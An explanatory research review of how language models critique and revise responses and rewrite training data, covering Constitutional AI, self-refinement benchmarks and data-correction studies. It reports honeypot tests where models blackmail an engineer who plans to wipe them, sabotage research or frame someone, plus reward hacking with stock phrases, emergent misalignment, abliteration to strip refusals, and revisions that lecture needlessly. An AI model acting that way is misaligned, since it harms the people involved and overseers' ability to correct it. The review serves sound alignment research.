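Suppose revision repairs 30% of bad drafts and spoils 10% of good ones. It then increases the share of good responses only if fewer than 75% of the drafts were good to begin with. Revision would raise a generator with 60% good drafts to 66%, but lower one with 90% good drafts to 84%. The stronger generator gets worse because its good drafts outnumber its bad ones nine to one, while the reviser is only three times as likely to repair a bad draft as to spoil a good one.

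Repeating the process does not remove the limit. If both rates stayed the same, the weaker generator would go from 60% to 66% to 69.6%, and the stronger one from 90% to 84% to 80.4%. Both would approach 75%. In practice the repair rate probably falls as the easy faults disappear.

Using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising sets b to zero in the formula, so any repair is a net gain. With that help, GPT-3.5 repaired about 35% of its wrong answers in Huang and colleagues' mathematics test. At that repair rate, spoiling just over 11% of its right answers would have cancelled the gain.

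A better first prompt raises p, which can make a useful reviser harmful. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with required words, the same refinement prompts raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original first prompt but lowered it from 81.8 to 75.1 with a better one. The formula predicts this if the break-even point lies between the two starting scores.

More recent data makes it possible to estimate both rates. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested Self-Refine on puzzles that ask for four numbers to be combined to make 24. They report repairs and spoiled answers as shares of all puzzles. Dividing by the number of wrong or right first answers gives a and b:

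| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Break-even point | Right after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 18% | 63% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 33% | 65% | 34% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 85% | 13% | 87% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 33% | 45% | 43% | 52% |

The percentages imply a set of about 100 puzzles, so the repair rates for the two strongest models are each based on around 15 wrong answers. GPT-4o gained the most, even though it changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Its revised answer was right about a third of the time whether the draft had been right or wrong, as if it had ignored the draft and solved the puzzle again.

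Wan and colleagues' own method revises answers without a critique. The model first describes the problem in general terms, listing the variables, the constraints and the type of solution needed, and then uses this description to answer again. GPT-4o mini corrected 83% of its wrong answers to the number puzzles this way and made only 5% of its right answers wrong. Its average over five reasoning tasks rose from 30% to 54%, whereas Self-Refine lowered it to 25%. These results show that a model can revise well without first saying what was wrong. But stating the problem precisely is a large part of solving these tasks, so the method may help less with advice or essays.

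### Finding the fault

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on tasks closer to alignment data. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays and humanities questions as well as mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides which of them an answer meets. The researchers tested 34 models, which could revise each answer up to four times. In self-refinement, the model decided for itself what to change. In guided refinement, it was told which criteria its last answer had failed.

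These are the percentages of answers that met every criterion:

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The stronger models could make nearly all the changes when they were told what to change, but hardly any otherwise. When feedback covered only half the criteria, they fixed the faults it covered and mostly left the others, as expected. There were exceptions in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0.

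Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without telling them which criteria they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. So the models could often find their own faults if they had a standard to compare the answer with, and had largely been held back by not knowing the grading criteria.

This result is encouraging for developers who can write down what they want, but the size of the effect is misleading. The researchers produced most checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the answer. They also used the same checklist to score the responses. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fair comparison would include the checklist in the first prompt, which might have produced much of the same improvement without any revision.

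When DeepSeek-R1 revised its answers without new information, it wrote about 70% less reasoning after the first answer and mostly affirmed that the answer was correct. In the first revision it fixed less than 3% of what was wrong and broke almost 6% of what was right. In the second it fixed 14% and broke 43%. These are evidently percentages of individual criteria, since so few of its answers met all of them.

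### Fixing the fault

A model may fail to correct its response even when it receives good feedback. After four rounds of being told exactly which criteria it had missed, Llama 3.1 8B still failed at least one in 70% of its answers. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues found a more extreme case in Vicuna-13B, a small open model that often repeated its answer or made up a conversation instead of revising, even with correct feedback.

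Larger and newer models also have trouble when a task has many rules. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models 200 tasks that required software tools, with about seven kinds of rule applying at once. A rule might limit the number of calls to a tool, require authorisation before the model reads certain data, or fix the length of the final answer. A program checked every step and described any violation in detail, so the models did not have to find their own mistakes. They still broke rules in more than half of the cases and made limited use of the feedback. No model completed more than 20% of the tasks while obeying every rule.

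Some of these failures are weak evidence about a model's ability to revise, because the model cannot undo the violation. For example, the task ends when a model exceeds the permitted number of exchanges. A model can rewrite an answer of the wrong length, but a change that satisfies one rule may break another, and a critique that lists only the current violation leaves out that risk.

In alignment data, how hard a fault is to repair probably depends on the kind of fault. If a draft fails to ask the power-grid architect about the earlier outage, a critique that points out the omission has almost supplied the repair. If the draft makes a false claim about how grids work, the model may correctly identify the claim as false but be unable to supply the correct explanation, so the revision may replace it with another made-up claim. Removing the claim is safer, but may make the response less useful.

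### Many revisions and a vote

One way to limit the damage from bad revisions is to revise several solutions and take the most common final answer. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction. They define the change in accuracy from one round to the next as recoveries, where the majority answer goes from wrong to right, minus regressions, where it goes from right to wrong.

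Regressions were limited, and accuracy rose overall. On a set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a vote over eight unrefined solutions and 58.0% with refinement. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose only from 79.0% to 81.6%. Individual corrections were much less reliable than the overall results. For some models and rounds, they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Many of these errors didn't change the vote because the spoiled solutions tended to give different answers.

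The critiques account for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained, since the smaller model still reached 55.6% without them. The experiment also does not show that refinement is a better use of compute than drafting more solutions, because the refined version used far more compute than the vote it was compared with.

Bilal and colleagues print one solution in full as an example of successful correction. The problem is about a triangle with two equal sides, and the right answer is 28°. The model had this answer from the start, but by the second round its argument for it was confused. In its critique, the model rejected the argument because of a right angle that does not appear in the problem, and proposed an equation that would make the unknown angle negative. In its revision, it did not use the equation, treated the wrong pair of angles as equal, and got 28° again. By the final round, five of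 the eight solutions had the right answer and the other three had three different wrong ones. The vote was therefore correct, but training a model on the printed solution would teach it incorrect geometry.

Voting also needs answers that can be counted, so it doesn't work for the advice to the architect. A developer can instead let a verifier choose between the draft and the revision, as Saunders and colleagues did when they allowed a model to keep its original summary. If the reviser repairs 30% of bad drafts and spoils 10% of good ones, and the verifier accepts 80% of the repairs but only 20% of the spoiled versions, the effective repair rate falls to 24% and the effective spoiling rate to 2%. This raises the break-even point from 75% to about 92%. The generator whose drafts are good 90% of the time now improves to 90.6% instead of falling to 84%. If the verifier misses the same errors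 as the reviser, it will accept more of the spoiled versions.

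## What happens when responses are revised against written principles?

Lee and colleagues found, using checklists, that models revise much better when they have criteria to compare a response with. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to harmful responses, using a short list of general principles instead of a checklist for each problem. Researchers at Anthropic used this method to train an assistant without asking people to label which responses were harmful.

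Better responses do not guarantee a better trained model, and many later studies of the method measured only one of the two.

### From a harmful draft to a training example

The method starts with a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness alone, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. The prompts come from red-teaming, in which people try to bait a model into producing harmful text. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then ask the model to identify how its response is harmful, unethical or illegal. Its critique is that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers next ask for a rewrite without any harmful content, and the revision advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

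Each of the 16 principles is a pair of requests like these, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many are nearly the same, while others address specific concerns, such as sexism or suitability for young children. The model criticises and revises its response four times per prompt, using a randomly drawn principle each time.

For training, the researchers paired each revision with the original prompt and left out the draft and the critique. The training example shows a user asking about wifi and an assistant immediately declining. A model trained on such examples learns to give the revised answer on its first attempt, but not to criticise itself.

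People had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335, for a total of 182,831. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revised responses, and the researchers trained on all of them. They also mixed in about 271,000 unrevised responses to ordinary requests to keep the model helpful. They did no filtering at this stage, so failed revisions went into the training data along with successful ones.

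### Did the responses improve?

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, and helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall is intended, because refusing to help someone break into a network is less helpful to that person.

The harmlessness scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Bai and colleagues warn that preference models are less well calibrated at high values, so the later increases may not reflect real improvements. Anthropic also collected the human comparisons when its instructions probably led raters to favour evasive responses, so a revision might have scored higher just by saying less. But when the researchers read samples, they found the revisions were rarely evasive. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to see.

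*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system where critics with assigned roles give feedback to a generator. With Qwen3-8B, the first round of feedback brought most of the improvement on a safety benchmark.

Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores in Bai and colleagues' experiment. They expected a longer list to make the revisions more varied and so help later reinforcement learning, but did not measure this. *C3AI* (2025), a study of constitution design, also found that a short list can be enough, and built an effective constitution from 15 of 58 candidate principles.

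### How much does the critique matter?

Bai and colleagues also had models revise their drafts without writing a critique first. Revisions based on critiques generally scored as more harmless for small models, but the difference was barely noticeable for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts.

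In one printed example, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store, and the draft gives tips. Nearly all the improvement comes in the first revision, which replaces the tips with advice against theft and a suggestion to try food banks. The second critique describes this response as perfect. The third is that the response should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth, apparently based on the principle about young children, is that talk of illegality may be too intense for them, and the final revision removes the point that the third critique had asked for.

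The instruction to rewrite probably accounts for much of the improvement, because it already specifies the fault to remove. A model that can recognize hacking as illegal can follow that instruction without a critique, or despite a bad one. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' objection that the drafting prompt never included a request for a harmless response. Some of the improvement may come simply from adding that request.

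The break-even formula also predicts that revision helps here, because so few drafts are acceptable. If only 5% are, a careless reviser that repairs 60% of the bad drafts and spoils 30% of the good ones still raises the acceptable share to about 60%.

In mathematics, the content of the critique seems to matter more. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained small models on a larger model's critiques of their mistakes, together with corrected solutions. Their ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, link the gains to how specific and relevant the critiques were. This makes sense because a model told to remove every error from a solution still has to find them, whereas an instruction to remove help with a crime almost specifies the new response.

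A good critique may not lead to a good revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tested critiques of written work. A judge that never saw the revisions gave higher marks to critiques from larger models, but those critiques did not reliably produce greater improvements. How much a critique helped also depended on which model did the revising.

### Small models that miss the harm

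A clear instruction to rewrite is not always enough. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests from HarmBench. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse through abliteration, which removes one direction from the models' internal activity. Each model then wrote a draft, critiqued it and revised it, with no further training.

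The two models based on Llama improved the most. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful revisions in several categories of request. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved less, mainly because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful advice. The revision prompt for every model included an instruction to refuse if the question itself was harmful, so the failures show that a small model can ignore a plain instruction, perhaps because it has just approved the draft in its critique.

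The ordinary Llama 3.1 model failed in a different way. It often identified the harm but then added warnings and left the harmful content in place. The failure was in the revision, so a more accurate critique wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

After abliteration, Qwen 2.5 still had some of the relevant knowledge and correctly answered 82% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. But when asked directly whether an action was wrong, it almost always answered no, and its accuracy on a test of everyday morality fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance. A developer who tested this model only with multiple-choice questions would overestimate its ability as a critic. The comparison between model families is less informative, because abliteration damaged Qwen and Gemma more than the Llama models.

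### Revision without training

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises responses when a user asks a question instead of preparing training data in advance. The drafting prompt includes the whole constitution, and the model then rates its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and a revision. Otherwise, the user gets the draft. This design largely meets Kamoi and colleagues' objection, because the model sees the same principles when drafting as when revising.

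The researchers chose principles that the models had probably not learned to follow, such as including gentle humour or a historical parallel from outside the West. They took 500 prompts from each of two red-teaming collections, with 12 principles for one and 10 for the other. GPT-4.1 judged how well each response followed each principle. These are the percentages of its ratings that counted as violations:

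| Model | 12 principles: draft | 12 principles: Reflect | 10 principles: draft | 10 principles: Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Revision reduced violations in every case, even though the drafting prompt contained the principles. This result is better evidence for revision than Bai and colleagues' scores, at least for principles that are easy to overlook. The judge agreed with human raters 81% to 89% of the time on whether a response violated a principle, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

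However, a response can follow the principles without being good. In one example, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores, and the draft gives sensible advice. One principle calls for major events in US history, so the revision adds the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad. The revision satisfies the principle, but few parents would prefer it to the draft. Bell and colleagues also suspect that their judge favours responses that mention each principle explicitly.

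When Self-Refine was adapted to use a constitution, its full loop left fewer violations than Reflect on the 12 unusual principles (1.4% compared with 3.5%). But it used 28 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as drafting alone, while Reflect used five times as many.

With a conventional constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 mini's drafts violated a principle 0.27% of the time. Reflect lowered this to 0.20%, while Self-Refine raised it to 0.53%. If the test used 500 prompts, these rates amount to four, three and eight violations, so the differences may be due to chance. They still match the break-even formula's prediction for when nearly every draft is good. Reflect's first check limits the harm from revision by leaving most good drafts unchanged.

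In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) replaced the principles with articles of the French penal code. A model first sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model under test then checks its draft against the relevant articles and revises it once. The researchers compared this with four rounds of critique and revision under Anthropic's original principles, but did not train a model with either method.

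On 1,000 prompts designed to get past safety training, GPT-5 judged these percentages of responses to be harmful:

| Model | Draft | Four rounds of Constitutional AI | One round of Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |

Statutory AI also took less than half as long per prompt. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm overall but ranked the methods in the same order.

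The large drop from the drafts shows that critique and revision still help more recent models when the prompts are hard enough. It is less clear that the legal articles caused the difference between the two methods, because Statutory AI's revision prompt is also much stricter than Anthropic's. It forbids anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction, which probably helps against disguised requests. Delage and colleagues did not test that prompt without the articles, and they say it is an open question whether the name of the theme would have been enough.

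The comparison also covers only prompts on the five themes. All the prompts were adversarial, so the results don't show how often either method would worsen a good answer to a harmless question.

### Models trained on the revisions

Bai and colleagues tested whether the revisions had produced a better model by asking crowdworkers to converse with pairs of models and choose the better response at each step. The model trained on revisions was less harmful than one trained only on human ratings of helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both of those models. The two models trained on ratings had also been through reinforcement learning, so these results don't directly compare revisions with human ratings.

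The researchers trained further models on one, two, three and four rounds of revisions but published no comparison of them, so it is unknown whether the later rounds, which changed the text only slightly, improved the trained model. They also did not train a model on revisions written without critiques. The next section describes an ablation of rewriting that Anthropic ran in 2026.

Constitutional AI surpassed training on human ratings of harmlessness only after a second stage, which selects responses instead of revising them. The model trained on revisions writes two responses to each red-team prompt, and a judge picks the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The judge's choices train a preference model, which provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

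Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could identify the better of two responses. They used 438 pairs in which the better response was already known, including 217 new pairs designed to be difficult. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels did best. Large language models came closer when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the preference models. The pairs came from a fixed test set, so the results do not measure a generation-verification gap.

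After the second stage, crowdworkers rated the model as less harmful than the one trained on human ratings of harmlessness, with little loss of helpfulness. But the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, whereas the ratings used to train the other model had probably favored evasive responses. This gave the new model an advantage unrelated to whether people or an AI supplied the labels. Too much reinforcement learning also led to reward hacking, with the model adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to red-team prompts.

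Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, using 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score for general conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn.

Some of the trained model's responses ended in a loop, wishing the user a great day over and over with a smiley each time. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions and concluded that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, because Zhang trained only one size of model and did not try cleaning the data, although a simple program could have found and discarded the revisions with repeated emojis. The loops are better evidence that developers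 should filter revisions before training on them.

Zhang's main example also shows how revision can make a response less useful. A user asks which bank robbers got away with it, and the draft begins a list of famous robbers. The critique identifies nothing offensive in the response but flags the question as possibly glorifying crime. The revision opens with a lecture on the severity of crime.

The choice of principles can have a large effect on the trained model. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Mistral 7B by the same procedure but with different lists of ten principles. One list included avoiding harmful information and upholding ethical standards. The other was almost entirely about style, such as using clear paragraphs. On 100 red-team prompts, the first model made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses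 and the second in 37%. The revision prompt for both models included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, but this did not make up for the missing principles. The principles also guided the judge in the preference stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the critiques and revisions.

Reflect also used its revisions as training data, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 of them and testing it without the constitution in its prompt. The model's average score for following the 12 unusual principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the full Reflect procedure's 4.65. This shows that a model can learn such principles from a small amount of text, but it doesn't show that the text had to be revised first. The drafts written with the constitution in the prompt already averaged 4.55, and Reflect did not train a model on those drafts for comparison.

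They also trained a model on pairs of a draft and its revision, with the revision marked as better. It scored only 1.70. One possible reason is that both responses in a pair usually followed the principles, so the model could learn little about the principles from the difference between the two responses. The training settings were also much gentler.

Reflect sometimes produced worse final responses with the fine-tuned models than with an ordinary model. Bell, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name without following them. The models' drafts then passed the self-evaluation and never reached the critique.

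## Is it better to rewrite bad responses than to filter them out?

A developer who finds a bad response in a training set can discard it or replace it with a better one. Discarding takes less work and can't introduce new faults, but it leaves the model with no example of how to handle that prompt. Two studies from 2026 trained models on data treated in these ways, and in both, discarding bad responses achieved little. They provide much less evidence on whether any benefit from rewriting arises because models are better at judging responses than at writing them.

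### Filtering for the right action

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it unethically. In one, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reads a company's email. It learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models then blackmail Kyle. Two other honeypots tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

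Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge, the assistant had resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well. They think this preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations. If so, filtering with it could not have helped much.

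The judge kept only transcripts that showed the right action, but many of them barely explained why it was right. In one printed example, an assistant is inspecting fishing boats for damage when staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival AI system. The assistant discusses its goals at length and dismisses the sabotage in a sentence. A judge that checks only the action will pass this response as readily as a more thoughtful one.

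The researchers next had the model write its responses with added instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The judge again removed any response in which the assistant gave in. Training on the rest brought misbehaviour down to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts per data set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the advantage over plain filtering.

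This experiment shows the main weakness of filtering, although it involved no rewriting. The assistant did the right thing in both data sets, and only the text around the action differed. A filter could not have supplied that text if the generator rarely wrote it.

### The difficult-advice pipeline

Training on near copies of a test can fix the test without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built the advice data set that the power-grid prompt comes from, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. They made it in six steps:

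1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it.
5. Have Claude draft a response, with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Give a new instance of Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit the constitution as closely as possible.

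Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left out one of the two rewrites at a time:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered by a judge | 15% |
| Honeypots, written under added instructions and filtered | about 3% |
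| Difficult advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the response rewrite | 19% |

Rewriting the prompts made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. The rewrite was meant to make the prompts more realistic, for example by removing users who introduce themselves by name, and a honeypot test may not detect that kind of improvement. Rewriting the responses accounted for almost the whole effect, and training on three million tokens of sensible-looking advice without that step barely changed the model.

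Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the drafts, rewrote them, and was then trained on the result, so the experiment is an unusually clean case of a model improving its own training data without help from a stronger model.

### Why did the rewrite help?

One possible explanation is that judging is easier than writing. Claude may have noticed faults in a finished response that it had failed to avoid while drafting. The result is consistent with this, but Kutasov and colleagues did not measure it. They report no scores for the drafts and the rewrites, and no test of whether Claude could pick the best of several drafts.

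Access to the constitution doesn't explain the gain by itself, because the drafting model also had part of it. According to the paper's appendix, the system prompt for the draft included a relevant section on being safe, though the rewrite may have used a different passage.

However, the instructions for drafting and rewriting differed. Claude had to answer a worried user and keep the constitution in mind while drafting, but only had to bring a text into line with a document while rewriting. A better drafting prompt might therefore have achieved much of what the rewrite did. Clearer drafting instructions removed the benefit of refinement in Huang and colleagues' test with required words, and a well-chosen instruction lowered the honeypot rate from 15% to 3% without a second pass. Kutasov and colleagues tried at least seven instructions for the honeypots but report no such search for the advice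 drafts.

The rewrite also gave the model more computation. Claude wrote the responses in these data sets without extended thinking, the private reasoning that a model can do before it answers, and reviewing a draft probably let it do some of that reasoning. The published ablation compares a pipeline that uses more compute with one that uses less, but includes no version that uses the same compute to write fresh drafts or to choose the best of several. Extra attempts did about as well as critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, so they might have done as well as the rewrite here.

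Kutasov and colleagues expect that more recent models could draft and rewrite responses in one step. If they are right, a capable model with good instructions and enough room to think can achieve the same gain in a single attempt, without seeing a finished draft. The break-even formula also predicts that revision adds less as drafts get better.

The evidence somewhat favors the clearer instruction and the extra computation over easier judging, but the three overlap, because an instruction to align a text with a document also specifies what to judge. An experiment could settle the question by giving the drafting step the rewriter's exact instruction and the same number of tokens. If the trained model still misbehaved nearly 19% of the time, having a finished draft to revise must have mattered.

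### Correcting examples or deleting them

The Anthropic experiments never tried both filtering and rewriting on the same responses. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) did, using emergent misalignment as the test case. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to advocate harming people.

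The training set combined 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano chose a quarter of the bad examples at random and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of the data. One version kept the 1,712 chosen examples unchanged, and another deleted them. For the third, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given each question with its bad answer and wrote a correct answer of similar length, format and tone. The new answer had to give real advice instead of just referring the user to a doctor.

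Each version had three training runs with different random seeds and the same number of training steps. A judge then rated the answers to 56 general questions, with 20 answers per question. With the data untouched, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. These are the results after Epifano edited different shares of the bad examples:

| Bad examples edited | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
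|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The estimates are imprecise because they come from only three seeds. At 25%, the advantage of correction over deletion could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 13 points, and at 10% it could be due to chance. Correction also beat deletion for a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and for a data set of risky financial advice, where the gap was about 15 points. On new medical questions, the model's answers scored 13 points higher out of 100 after correction than after deletion of the same quarter.

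The design puts deletion at a slight disadvantage, but this can't explain the result. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model saw the remaining examples more than once after a deletion. Counting repeats, deleting a quarter of the bad examples reduced the number of bad examples it saw from about 6,850 to 5,900, while correcting a quarter reduced it to 5,100. Deleting half reduced it further, to about 4,600, but lowered misalignment by only 2.2 points, compared with 9 for correcting a quarter.

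Even so, the comparison only covers a filter that misses at least half of the bad data. Epifano did not test deleting all of it, although a judge that read the examples could tell bad medical advice from ordinary chat almost perfectly. The original model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, so a thorough filter would probably have worked well. Epifano cites a 2026 study by Dohun Lee and others in which filtering a similar mixture removed emergent misalignment, but filtering did no better than random deletion for six of seven behaviours that a model had picked up in ordinary fine-tuning. Correction is most attractive when a developer can find only some of the bad examples.

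### What in the corrections mattered?

Epifano also tested several other replacements. Paraphrasing a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice left misalignment at 29.6%, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. The data set's own correct answers, written by GPT-4o, worked about as well as Gemini's.

Adding correct answers to different prompts also reduced misalignment. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction. The remaining advantage of correcting answers to the original prompts was statistically clear in the first three runs but not in three further ones. Much of the benefit of rewriting may therefore come from adding good data, which a developer could also do by writing new examples.

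The same was true of repair after training. Epifano took the models trained on the untouched data and trained them for another 107 steps. Misalignment fell to 2.4% when the additional training used corrections of the bad examples, 2.5% when it used correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% when it used ordinary chat.

These experiments are weak evidence about the generation-verification gap, because one model wrote the corrections and a different one learned from them. Qwen may just have learned to imitate a better-behaved model. One of the controls makes this more likely. Epifano replaced the deleted examples with Stack Exchange questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Misalignment was 26.3% with the accepted human answers, hardly better than with deletion alone. It was 21.8% with Gemini's rewritten answers to the same questions, a clear difference according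 to two of the three judges. An explicit instruction to be careful and avoid harm added almost nothing, so whatever helped was already present in Gemini's ordinary answers.

Judging was still useful for deciding what to rewrite. Correcting the quarter of the bad examples that a judge rated most harmful lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter did. The advantage was smaller on Gemma and absent on the financial data. The judge cost a few dollars to run. Epifano also tried to estimate mathematically which examples had caused the misbehaviour. This took about 12 hours on an expensive processor and did no better than chance on a fresh test.

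Two other studies that Epifano cites found similar results with other kinds of replacement. In preliminary work, Engels and Nanda removed two of three unwanted traits from a Gemini model by substituting another model's responses to a small set of prompts, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Xiao and Aranguri found that reversing the label on a pair in preference data, so that the other response counted as better, reduced a harmful behaviour more than removing the pair did, but only at the largest of three scales.

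### Rewriting pre-training text

Developers can also rewrite pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the moderately unsafe ones to explain the risks or the history. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those into educational articles about the ethics involved.

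They pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text and gave them all the same safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which tends to wear safety training away, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
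| Rewritten unsafe pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The strict filter also removed much useful text, so a gentler one might have done less harm. Rewriting the moderately unsafe pages accounts for about 10 of the 24 points gained after filtering. The rest came from refusals and articles, which kept the topics of the worst pages but replaced nearly everything else. As in Epifano's study, a more capable model wrote the text.

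Rewriting can also lose information. One source page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent talks about racism and respect. The printed part of the conversation doesn't mention the place or the date.

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, found signs of the same problem in Portuguese. They selected ten billion tokens of web text that scored high for educational or scientific content and ten billion that scored low. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote both sets in four styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. They then continued training Llama 2 7B on each set, with or without the rewrites, and tested it on 44 Portuguese tasks, scored so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

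Rewriting added 3.4 points when the source text was good and only 0.5 when it was poor. On general knowledge, however, the rewrites lowered the score of the model trained on good text from 48.2 to 44.8, perhaps because the rewriter had distorted some facts. On ethics questions, rewriting added more than five points with either source. A smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters showed no consistent benefit.

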